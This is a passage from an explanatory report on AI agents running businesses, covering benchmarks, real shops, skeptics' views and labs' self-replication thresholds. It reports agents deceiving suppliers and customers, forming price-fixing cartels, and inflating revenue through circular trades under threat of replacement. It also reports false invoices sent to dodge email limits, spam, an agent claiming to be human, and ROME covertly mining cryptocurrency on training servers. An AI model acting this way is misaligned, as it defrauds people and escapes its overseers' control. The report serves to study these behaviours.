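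*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people. Three participants without e-commerce experience ran a simulated online shop for a year, starting with 3,000 yuan including a security deposit. They finished with about 217,600 yuan on average. The best agent, Qwen3.7-Max with a scaffold called Hermes, averaged about 59,500 yuan, or 27% of the human average.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each with two scaffolds. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than a simple rule-based program. The Hermes scaffold, which adds tools for planning, memory and running code, produced 53% higher final assets on average than a minimal scaffold, and nearly tripled the result for Qwen3.7-Max.

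The people stayed active all year, while many agents did less and less. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities. Qwen3.7-Max once misremembered the end date and stopped filling empty places with 83 days to go. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and its range shrank from 47 products to three.

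These failures fit Patel's complaint that models do not learn on the job as people do. An agent that writes down a wrong lesson may follow it for months and end up worse off. Agents can still accumulate money despite this weakness, since even the worst combination more than doubled its starting assets on average.

Both studies predate the latest models. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these in a simulated coffee trade with two farms, two roasters and two retailers. The simulation lasts 90 days, and the firms can bargain with one another. The model being tested runs one roaster, with $7,000 in cash, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

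Sonnet 5.5 also earned the most as a roaster, averaging $15,925 in net income over three runs. GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, and no other model earned more than $5,577. Three of the eight models did worse than a rule-based program, which earned $3,163. Sonnet 5.5 made about half of an optimistic estimate of what was possible.

Sonnet 5.5 owed much of its lead to hard bargaining. Its offers to farms averaged 15% below the asking price, and it paid about $4 per kilogram for coffee, while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that this mostly moved money from the farms to the roaster and did not create value. An agent can still use that money to pay for its servers, but its profit can overstate how much useful work it has done.

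### Collusion and deception

Agents have also made money through collusion and deception. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. In Vending-Bench 2, the same model deceived suppliers about its purchase history and falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund.

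A contest in July 2026 between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 produced more of this behavior. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026).

Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

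Misconduct does not seem necessary for a good score. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with "clean tactics", according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, who was citing Andon Labs but has an interest in the result because he runs OpenAI. Misconduct does not guarantee a good score either. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs and still underperformed, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence's *andon labs*.

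Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs says the model seemed to avoid unethical actions because of the possible consequences. It turned down one price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well only to avoid penalties might behave differently when it expects none.

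CoffeeBench tested the effect of pressure more directly. In the ordinary runs, no tested agent traded with or messaged the rival roaster. Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. The instructions said that profit was irrelevant and left the method entirely to the agent.

GPT-6 Astra responded by proposing circular trades, in which two firms sell each other the same goods at an inflated price. When Astra ran both roasters, each sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each firm recorded $30,000 in revenue, but neither was better off.

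A profit target of $8,000 led to a similar scheme. Each roaster bought a kilogram of unroasted coffee for about $7 and sold it to the other for $12,000. Both recorded almost $12,000 in profit, because the kilogram each had bought from the other stayed in its accounts as stock valued at $12,000. One roaster later turned away real orders from both retailers, since roasting would have used up the expensive coffee first.

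The researchers then changed the accounting so that firms had to mark down overpriced stock at the end. The table shows how many runs out of three included an inflated circular trade.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, no markdown | Profit target, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
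| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time, so the outcome depended on both agents. Marking down the stock made the trades rare but did not end the manipulation. Late in the run, the two Astra agents stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the new rule allowed.

Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, eliminated the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost. This suggests that a careful owner can prevent some misconduct with little effort.

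Astra's schemes required a good understanding of unfamiliar accounting rules, which is some evidence of generality. They are poor evidence that it can acquire resources, because the trades brought in no cash. They also show why a money-making test should count money received from independent customers, because an agent with a cooperative partner can create any amount of revenue on paper.

### How simulators mislead

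The agents may cheat partly because they can tell that the people they deal with are simulated. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer, quotes Claude Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Andon Labs' co-founder doubts whether models separate simulation from reality as reliably as people do. People who lie in a board game do not usually defraud their customers the next day, but models that cheat in a simulation might also cheat real customers.

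Agents might therefore treat real customers better than they treat simulated ones. They might also treat them worse, if they held back in the simulation because they suspected that the simulator would punish cheating. Either way, the results are better evidence of what agents can do than of what they would do in a real business.

Simulators also tend to make earning money too easy, partly because they supply the customers that Bottleneck Labs' agents could not find. In MerchantBench, three people without experience turned 3,000 yuan into more than 70 times as much within a year, which very few new shopkeepers manage. The best agent's roughly twentyfold gain should not count as passing Suleyman's test, even though it is a larger multiple than the test requires, because growing a tiny sum in an easy simulated market is much easier than turning $100,000 into $1 million in a real one.

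Pan and colleagues acknowledge that Business Arena does not test whether an agent can update a live storefront or manage a real inbox. Its structured tools let the agent act on a decision directly, whereas a real website might change its layout or log the agent out. The agent also doesn't have to open a bank account in the simulators.

In other ways, simulators make agents look less capable than they are. A human founder who is bad at retail can start a different business, but an agent in Vending-Bench has to keep running its machine. Limits on memory and tools can also hide skills. GPT-6 Astra issued more than half of its CoffeeBench trading commands through a Python script it wrote. A scaffold that allowed only one prepared command at a time would have prevented this.

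## Results with real money

Anthropic and Andon Labs began testing an agent on real customers in early 2025, when they opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

### The office shop that lost money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a shop for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

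The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it lost money, often through mistakes that a novice seller would avoid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, so the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes, which it then priced below cost.

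One employee asked why the agent offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It did this even though it could keep notes, which makes it a clear real-world case of the weakness Patel complains about.

On 31 March it also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, as if it were human, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

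People did a lot of the work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, according to the agent's instructions, would charge by the hour for physical labor. The agent's email tool could not send real messages, so the staff also played the wholesalers, without the agent knowing. The trial therefore had real customers but no real suppliers, which made it a better test of selling than of buying.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) puts their combined sales at more than $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine before the cost of the goods. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

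In the worst example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. During the same promotion it offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It eventually calculated that the promised goods would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and then canceled the orders. The customers were colleagues enjoying a joke, and strangers might not have accepted the cancellations so easily.

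### How the office shop improved

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published in December, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and it had expanded to New York and London.

Several things had changed besides the model. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was one of the most effective changes. Prices went up and promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

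Anthropic made another, less successful change by adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots.

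The business was also very small. In one message, the chief executive reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a quarterly target of $15,000. The message gave the amount still needed as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

This is real progress in less than a year, but it doesn't meet the definition of autonomous money-making, because people still made some of the decisions. The agent couldn't pay for anything, so a human had to approve each purchase. People also stopped it from making bad deals. The two agents were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

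The shop's positive margin on snacks and T-shirts may not have covered the cost of running its models or the wages of the people who delivered the goods and kept rebuilding the software. The shop eventually made a profit on some tungsten cubes, but this was much easier once Andon Labs had bought a laser-etching machine to engrave them. Part of the improvement may also have come from easier customers, since Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals.

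### A boutique in San Francisco

Andon Labs' next shop, Andon Market, opened to the public in April 2026 and had much higher costs. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. If the rent came out of the $100,000, the money would last about 13 months.

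*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that had to open a store and make a profit. The agent designed the brand, chose the stock and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), people greet customers and restock the shelves.

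The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. Some of that was presumably one-time spending on things like paint and shelves, but the agent also made mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also forgot to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days.

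bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, gives the agent's own estimate that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. That looks optimistic if it refers to sales. The rent alone is about $250 a day. If the shop pays half the selling price for its goods, $500 of sales leaves $250, so the rent would take everything and leave nothing for wages.

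Stan reports that by mid-August, after about four months, the shop had made sales but still no profit. By then the agent had also struggled with an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. The lateness left the shop closed for hours at a time, according to a company post quoted by Barmann (2026) in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*.

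The agent recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. As a replacement, the agent recommended someone who had missed the original interview.

In Fortune (2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers". The dismissal doesn't quite fit that description, since people told the agent which question to consider and where to look before it made its recommendation. Barmann also thinks the people behind the project seem to have led the agent to the decision. People therefore helped with a decision as well as with shelves, and the shop would probably have done worse without that help.

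### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages the café, and human baristas make and serve the coffee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported more than $4,000 in revenue in the first 14 days.

Almost a third of that came from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for a free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The agent deserves credit for negotiating both. But the café still had to make the 300 coffees, which it had sold for about $3.17 each, and neither deal shows how many ordinary customers would keep coming back. Without the two deals, the café took in roughly $195 a day.

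By early May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The latest figures come from a screen on the café's wall, which a visitor described in Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). By June, the starting stake of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had fallen by 93.8% to 18,486 kronor in under three months.

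The fall in cash shown on the screen may overstate the café's loss. PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit among the agent's first tasks. If the deposit came out of the budget and the landlord returns it, the loss is only about half the fall in cash. Any equipment the café bought would also still be worth something. But the cash balance matters more for self-support, and the café had less than $2,000 left.

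The agent spent some of the money on food that the café could not use. Willison (2026) reports that it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff explained this, it suggested using the high-speed oven, but they said the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Barista Kajetan Grzelczak told AFP that "ordering isn't really her strong suit", according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. He had built a "wall of shame" to display the purchases, including ten liters of cooking oil.

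The same agent read the lease, drew up a list of permits and approvals, screened job applicants and hired two baristas. It could handle work done through documents and messages, but it ordered eggs without checking whether anyone could cook them. A barista can easily correct such a mistake, but usually only after the delivery has arrived.

### Two trials without a shop

Bottleneck Labs' agents had no premises or staff. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the 24-hour trial, in which the agent had to grow an iPhone app that already had 61 users.

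The AI improved the app's code but spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site for new software, and login errors hindered its paid advertising. As the deadline approached, it arranged to pay 50 people to test the app and encouraged them to buy it. It also sent existing users a lot of unwanted email. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free. The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue.

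Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which is exactly what the testers cost. The other $347.50 is most likely the cost of running the model, which the company paid. The agent read 320.7 million tokens, so that would be a little over $1 per million. If the agent had paid this bill itself, it would have had only $2.50 of its $350 left to spend.

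Some of the obstacles had little to do with business skill. The bank's card-issuing system was broken, which Bottleneck Labs says it had not properly tested for. Websites also blocked the agent because it was a bot. A human founder would rarely meet such barriers, so this trial is weak evidence against the agent's generality.

The second trial, with seven agents, took place in August 2026. Its only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself, and the agents together attracted 11 genuine visitors, according to Bottleneck Labs. That is too few to show whether anybody wanted what they were selling. If 2% of visitors to a decent website buy something, 11 visitors would produce no sales about 80% of the time.

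The agents mostly tried to make up for this with email, and sent 2,797 messages. Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite resumes and collected about 780 addresses from job seekers on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One job seeker complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Qwen 3.8 sold reviews of computer code and sent so many messages that its email provider blocked it. It bought a subscription from a second provider, which also blocked it after 113 more emails.

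Qwen then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails an invoice to whoever is being billed. It used this to send the 50 false invoices mentioned earlier, which ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. Grok sent another $81 worth after reaching its own email limit. Qwen had considered whether the invoices were too aggressive and decided that they were a legitimate way to follow up a free review. It seems to have used them more to get around the email limits than to trick people into paying, though the difference would have mattered little to anyone who paid by mistake.

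Some agents misbehaved more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had spammed users in the first trial, offered to repair websites in the second. It sent 20 messages, got no replies and turned to other forms of publicity. Meta's Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 of its 72 hours.

### How much the trials can show

The table compares the trials. In every one of them, a company supplied the money and could stop the agent.

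| Trial | Who decided | Who held the account | Net result | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, early 2025 | The agent | People handled the real purchases | Loss | Invented a payment account and claimed to be human |
| Office shops, late 2025 | Agents, but people approved purchases and undid bad deals | People; the agents could not pay | Few loss-making weeks | Nearly made an illegal contract and offered illegally low pay |
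| Andon Market, 2026 | The agent, but people prompted and reviewed a dismissal | Andon Labs, which gave the agent a card | $13,000 loss in April; no profit by August | Did not always tell job applicants it was an AI |
| Andon Café, 2026 | The agent | Andon Labs supplied the budget | Cash down 281,514 kronor by June | Mostly bad orders rather than misconduct |
| One agent, 24 hours | The agent | Bottleneck Labs set it up; the agent could spend | $447 loss | Paid people to become users; spam |
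| Seven agents, 72 hours | The agents, until staff halted two of them | Bottleneck Labs set them up; the agents could spend | About $3,160 loss, including model costs | $12,431 of invoices for work not done; spam |

All this evidence comes from companies' own accounts and news reports rather than peer-reviewed studies. Each shop is also a single case. Most models in Business Arena lost money at least once, so one bad result is weak evidence of how a model would usually do. A model that failed in one shop might have succeeded with a different product or a cheaper lease.

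The two Bottleneck Labs trials were very short. The shops had more time, but nobody ran similar shops with human managers for comparison. Many new cafés lose money, and paying $7,500 a month to sell candles and board games might be a bad idea whoever manages the shop.

The specific mistakes are more convincing evidence of poor judgment than the losses, because they don't need a comparison. An agent clearly should not sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000, or order eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them. A competent manager would easily avoid these errors and the months-long delay over the late employee. The errors involved different models over more than a year, so they are unlikely to be the fault of one model or a short period.

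### Freelance work with a customer already found

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, so the agents don't have to find customers. The projects come from fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

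Manus, the best agent when the test launched, completed six of the 240 projects to that standard (the 2.5% that Qu and colleagues cite). Common problems included damaged or missing files, unfinished work and poor quality. Agents have improved much on other tests since then, so this score is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

The benchmark is closer to the weak form of the economic test than to running a business, and no one pays the agent. But it helps explain why the agents of 2025 found it so hard to make money. Even with a steady supply of orders, they would have had to refund nearly all of them. In 2026, some of the Bottleneck Labs agents could do useful work but had no customers. Qwen persuaded one programmer to publicly recommend its code reviews in exchange for a free one, and he described the service as useful.

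### Resources that nobody asked an agent to get

All these agents were following instructions to make money. The best-known case of an agent acquiring resources without being asked comes from a paper on ROME, an agent model that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba described in late 2025.

Researchers were training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning on tasks that involved tools and code when Alibaba's cloud firewall began to report security violations from the training servers. They first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning, and when the researchers checked their training records, they found that the violations had occurred while the agent was running code. ROME had opened a concealed connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency, which means doing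 calculations in return for digital coins.

According to the paper, no instruction had mentioned mining or outside connections. The researchers consider the behavior a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely.

This is better evidence about propensity than most of the business trials, because the agent took something that its task did not require and its developers had not offered. It is much weaker evidence that an AI can support itself. The paper does not show that ROME kept any coins, spent them, or had a plan for them. ROME may have been repeating a pattern from its training data, which probably included plenty of mining code, without anything like a desire for money. It also did not need to find a customer. Mining on rented processors usually costs more than it brings in, but Alibaba was paying for the ones ROME used.

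Other agents have shown more restraint, or less initiative. According to Andon Labs' 2025 report, its vending agents tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as a growing business would, but never refused maintenance or a shutdown. One of them filled its notes with talk of "empire" and "nuclear" authority while it waited for staff to process refunds, but did not act on it. Luna applied for credit to fund its shop, which is normal for a shopkeeper. Almost all of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial chose to sleep most of the time.

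## How skeptics, developers and safety researchers treat the results

In late 2025 The Wall Street Journal let one of Anthropic's agents run a vending kiosk for its staff. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, and the trial ended after three weeks. Futurism's *King Claudius* presented this as a reason to doubt that AI is ready to revolutionize the economy. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the same losses under the title *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). The entry counts them as harm because the agent's pricing and sales decisions led directly to financial loss. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD says the database does not represent its official views.

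### How the skeptics explain agents

Marcus, LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have published detailed responses to the shops or the simulated businesses. But all four have written about AI agents in general, which gives some idea of how they would explain a loss or a profit.

Marcus predicted on 1 January 2025 that companies would hype agents all year, but that agents would stay unreliable except perhaps in very narrow uses. In August he wrote in an essay that agents had mostly been a dud. He argued that language models imitate what people write about a task without understanding it, and that their errors build up over many steps. The office shop fits this description well, since the AI running it agreed to end its discounts and brought them back within days.

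Marcus might not give a language model much credit for a profit either. In July 2025 he argued that models that solve problems by running code had vindicated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. GPT-6 Astra issued most of its CoffeeBench trading commands through a script it had written, so he could count its profit as a success for his own approach. He has recommended such combinations for decades, so he would be applying a view he held long before the result. But nearly every capable agent can run code, so it is hard to find a success that would count against his view.

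LeCun's explanation is that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions. In a 2022 position paper he argued that an intelligent agent needs a "world model", a learned simulation it can use to compare plans before acting on one. The Stockholm café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, which looks like a failure to do this. There could also be a simpler cause. For example, perhaps nobody gave the agent a list of the equipment.

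LeCun tends to compare AI with cats, which he says understand the physical world better than language models do, and with teenagers, who learn to drive in about 20 hours. An agent could make a large profit selling phone cases online without matching either, so he could accept that the profit was real and still maintain that AI falls short of both.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to making a prediction about AI-run businesses. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using in business. They also expected more of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

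Andon Market, the shop in San Francisco, supports this so far. An employee told IEEE Spectrum that it's "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He sometimes ignored the agent's instructions to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. The agent also repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

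A reporter for SFGate, also quoted by Slashdot, was harsher. He found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, complained that people still had to approve the agent's decisions, and doubted that the experiment could produce proper results. If he is right about the approvals, it would be hard to attribute either the losses or any later profit to the agent alone, because the people who approve its decisions share responsibility for them.

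### Have the goalposts moved?

AI enthusiasts often accuse skeptics of demanding a harder test whenever AI passes the last one. Skeptics' statements with known dates give this accusation some support, but not for tests of making money.

LeCun made the clearest failed prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought even a future "GPT-5000" would not learn this, because no text explains something so obvious. By 2023, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun had chosen the example himself, which weakens the reply he could make that a right answer in words is not the same as understanding physics. He did not give up the theory behind his prediction.

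Marcus did raise his requirements, but he published them in advance. In 2022 he offered to concede if AI could do at least three of his five tasks by 2029. Under his 2024 bet with Brundage, Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The ten include several of the old tasks and three that call for prize-caliber work. Brundage needs at least one such achievement to win, which is more than most people can manage, but he agreed to those terms.

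Narayanan and Kapoor reject milestones altogether, which makes their view that AI is a normal technology difficult to disprove with any single result. However, in late 2025 they published a statement of common ground with Kokotajlo and other AI 2027 authors, whose scenario has automated AI research leading to superintelligence within a few years. Both groups agreed that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future, though one profitable agent would fall far short of strong AGI.

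None of the four appears to have said that an agent's earnings would change his mind. If an agent passed Suleyman's test, they could dismiss the result without contradicting themselves or changing their criteria. A profit would therefore not resolve their disagreement with their opponents.

Optimists have also revised some of their predictions. Suleyman's two-year forecast for an AI to make $1 million expired in 2025, and he then expected an AI to pass the test in 2026.

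### Those who expect scaling to suffice

People who expect current methods to produce capable agents have mostly treated the losses as temporary. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire its first shopkeeper agent to run an office vending business, but saw clear ways to fix most of the failures. It blamed many of them on a weak scaffold and proposed better instructions and business software. It added that companies would use an imperfect AI if it was competitive with people at a lower cost. The Decoder called the trial an economic flop but reported that Anthropic still thought such agents could handle real business tasks around the clock.

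Anthropic had some evidence for blaming the scaffold for losses. In MerchantBench, a better scaffold nearly tripled one model's result. But this evidence also makes it harder to credit scaling with a later profit. Anthropic changed both the model and the scaffold before its office shops improved, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Andon Labs cites its own simulations as evidence of progress. In the blog post introducing Pion, its platform for AI-run companies, it says new models keep raising the record on Vending-Bench with no sign of a plateau. It attributes the losses at its shop and café partly to high rents and wages and expects both to make a profit eventually, according to a Japanese summary by technews (2026), *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*. That prediction is hard to refute because it has no date.

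Drawing on the trials, Petersson advises every major company to build an AI-run "shadow copy" of itself to find out how close it is to being replaceable, according to Fortune. His co-founder Backlund has joked that researchers should forget other scores and "just go straight for dollars", and that this would be AGI, according to *When AI Agents Run Businesses* (2026), The Indie Feed's summary of a podcast. The joke depends on the claim that profit proves generality, which few people in this camp have defended at length.

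Some of the best-known forecasters in the camp pay little attention to AI-run shops. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which is consistent with the early vending losses. Its main milestones are in programming and AI research, but it also includes something close to self-support. In the scenario's January 2027, a fictional company's safety team finds that its newest model might be able to survive and replicate on its own if it escaped. The model gains this ability through skill at research and hacking, without first running a profitable business.

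### Self-support in the companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. All three frameworks once included a threshold for a model's ability to replicate or support itself, but by early 2025 each company had removed or weakened it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, dealt with money most directly. It graded "model autonomy" on four levels.

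| Level | What the model could do | What OpenAI would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single steps toward getting resources, such as writing an email, but not pursue them reliably | Release |
| Medium | Earn money reliably if people supply bank accounts and similar support | Release |
| High | Survive and replicate outside the company if people explain the hardest steps | Further development, but no release |
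| Critical | Survive and replicate at a profit with minimal instruction | Neither |

The right-hand column applies to a model's level after OpenAI has added safeguards. An agent that passed Suleyman's test with a human holding the bank account would have reached only Medium, so OpenAI could still have released it. Profit alone was not enough for Critical, because the model also had to stay running and copy itself with little help. OpenAI already distinguished a model's ability to make money with a human sponsor from its ability to support itself.

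In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this scale with a framework that had formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a list of "research categories", which OpenAI thought could lead to severe harm but which did not yet meet its criteria for formal thresholds. The category still included a model that acquires resources to maintain and expand its operations and resists being shut down, but OpenAI no longer set a level of this capability at which it would have to withhold a model. The two thresholds that GPT-6.2 Astra met in November 2026 were for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

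Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made self-replication one of the triggers for AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections for its models. A model would meet this trigger by succeeding at 50% of a set of tasks meant to show early signs of self-replication. Anthropic was concerned about a model that could accumulate resources, for instance through fraud, and keep running despite attempts to shut it down. Anthropic said it would pause if a model reached the level before the protections were ready.

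In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model would reach by doing a wide range of software engineering tasks that each take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically require stricter protections. Anthropic also added a separate threshold for automating AI research. It has revised the policy several times since then.

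Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, came closest to METR's definition of ARA. Its threshold for autonomy described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. If tests indicated that a model was approaching a threshold, the company would draw up a plan to protect the model's weights and limit its use.

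The February 2025 version no longer had this threshold. Google DeepMind had added levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model could undermine human control undetected, and proposed automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as a first response. In September 2025 it also added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The instrumental reasoning levels might cover a model that rented servers and hid them from its developer, but probably not one that openly paid its own bills.

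The three companies may have good reasons for putting AI research first in their frameworks. But under the 2025 versions, an agent that began paying for its own computing power would not have triggered an automatic halt. Someone would first have had to connect its income to another threshold, such as cybersecurity. None of the frameworks covers people who download open models.

### Andon Labs as evaluator and entrepreneur

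Andon Labs treats money-making by AI as a danger and also builds companies for AI to run. Its founders, Petersson and Backlund, read about AI safety after studying machine learning. Backlund told Observer that the reading convinced them to start a business that would deal with AI's dangers and show people what AI can do.

In its early work on dangerous capabilities, Andon Labs tested whether models could remove their own safeguards or run large phishing campaigns, which trick people into revealing passwords. According to its post about Pion, the company worried most about models acquiring resources by running a business. An AI with harmful aims could save up the money it made to pursue them. Andon Labs created Vending-Bench to find out whether people should worry about losing control in this way, and chose a vending machine because it was the simplest business it could think of.

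In the post, Andon Labs distinguishes mistakes that should disappear as models become smarter, such as the email to the FBI about a $2 fee, from behavior that may get worse as models improve, such as collusion and deception. It says that Anthropic changed how it trained Claude Opus 4.8 after Vending-Bench exposed deception in earlier models, and that the new model deceived people much less.

On 14 September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion to outsiders. Slashdot quotes its description of Pion as an "agent designed to run any company fully autonomously". According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the user sets a general direction and can step in at any level, while a supervising agent called Andonos keeps the other agents on course and reports back. The agents have email, a phone, a browser, banking and a secure computer. Andon Labs had used the system for more than a year to run its vending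 machines, shop, café and radio stations. It admitted at the launch that the businesses on Pion were still losing money.

One reason Andon Labs gives for letting other people use it is that they can run experiments in far more industries than the company could alone. The company also wants the public, researchers and policymakers to know how well AI can acquire resources, so that they can decide where in society they want AI. According to Observer, when the founders opened the San Francisco shop, they wrote that "this future is coming regardless" and that they would rather run such businesses first while monitoring every interaction.

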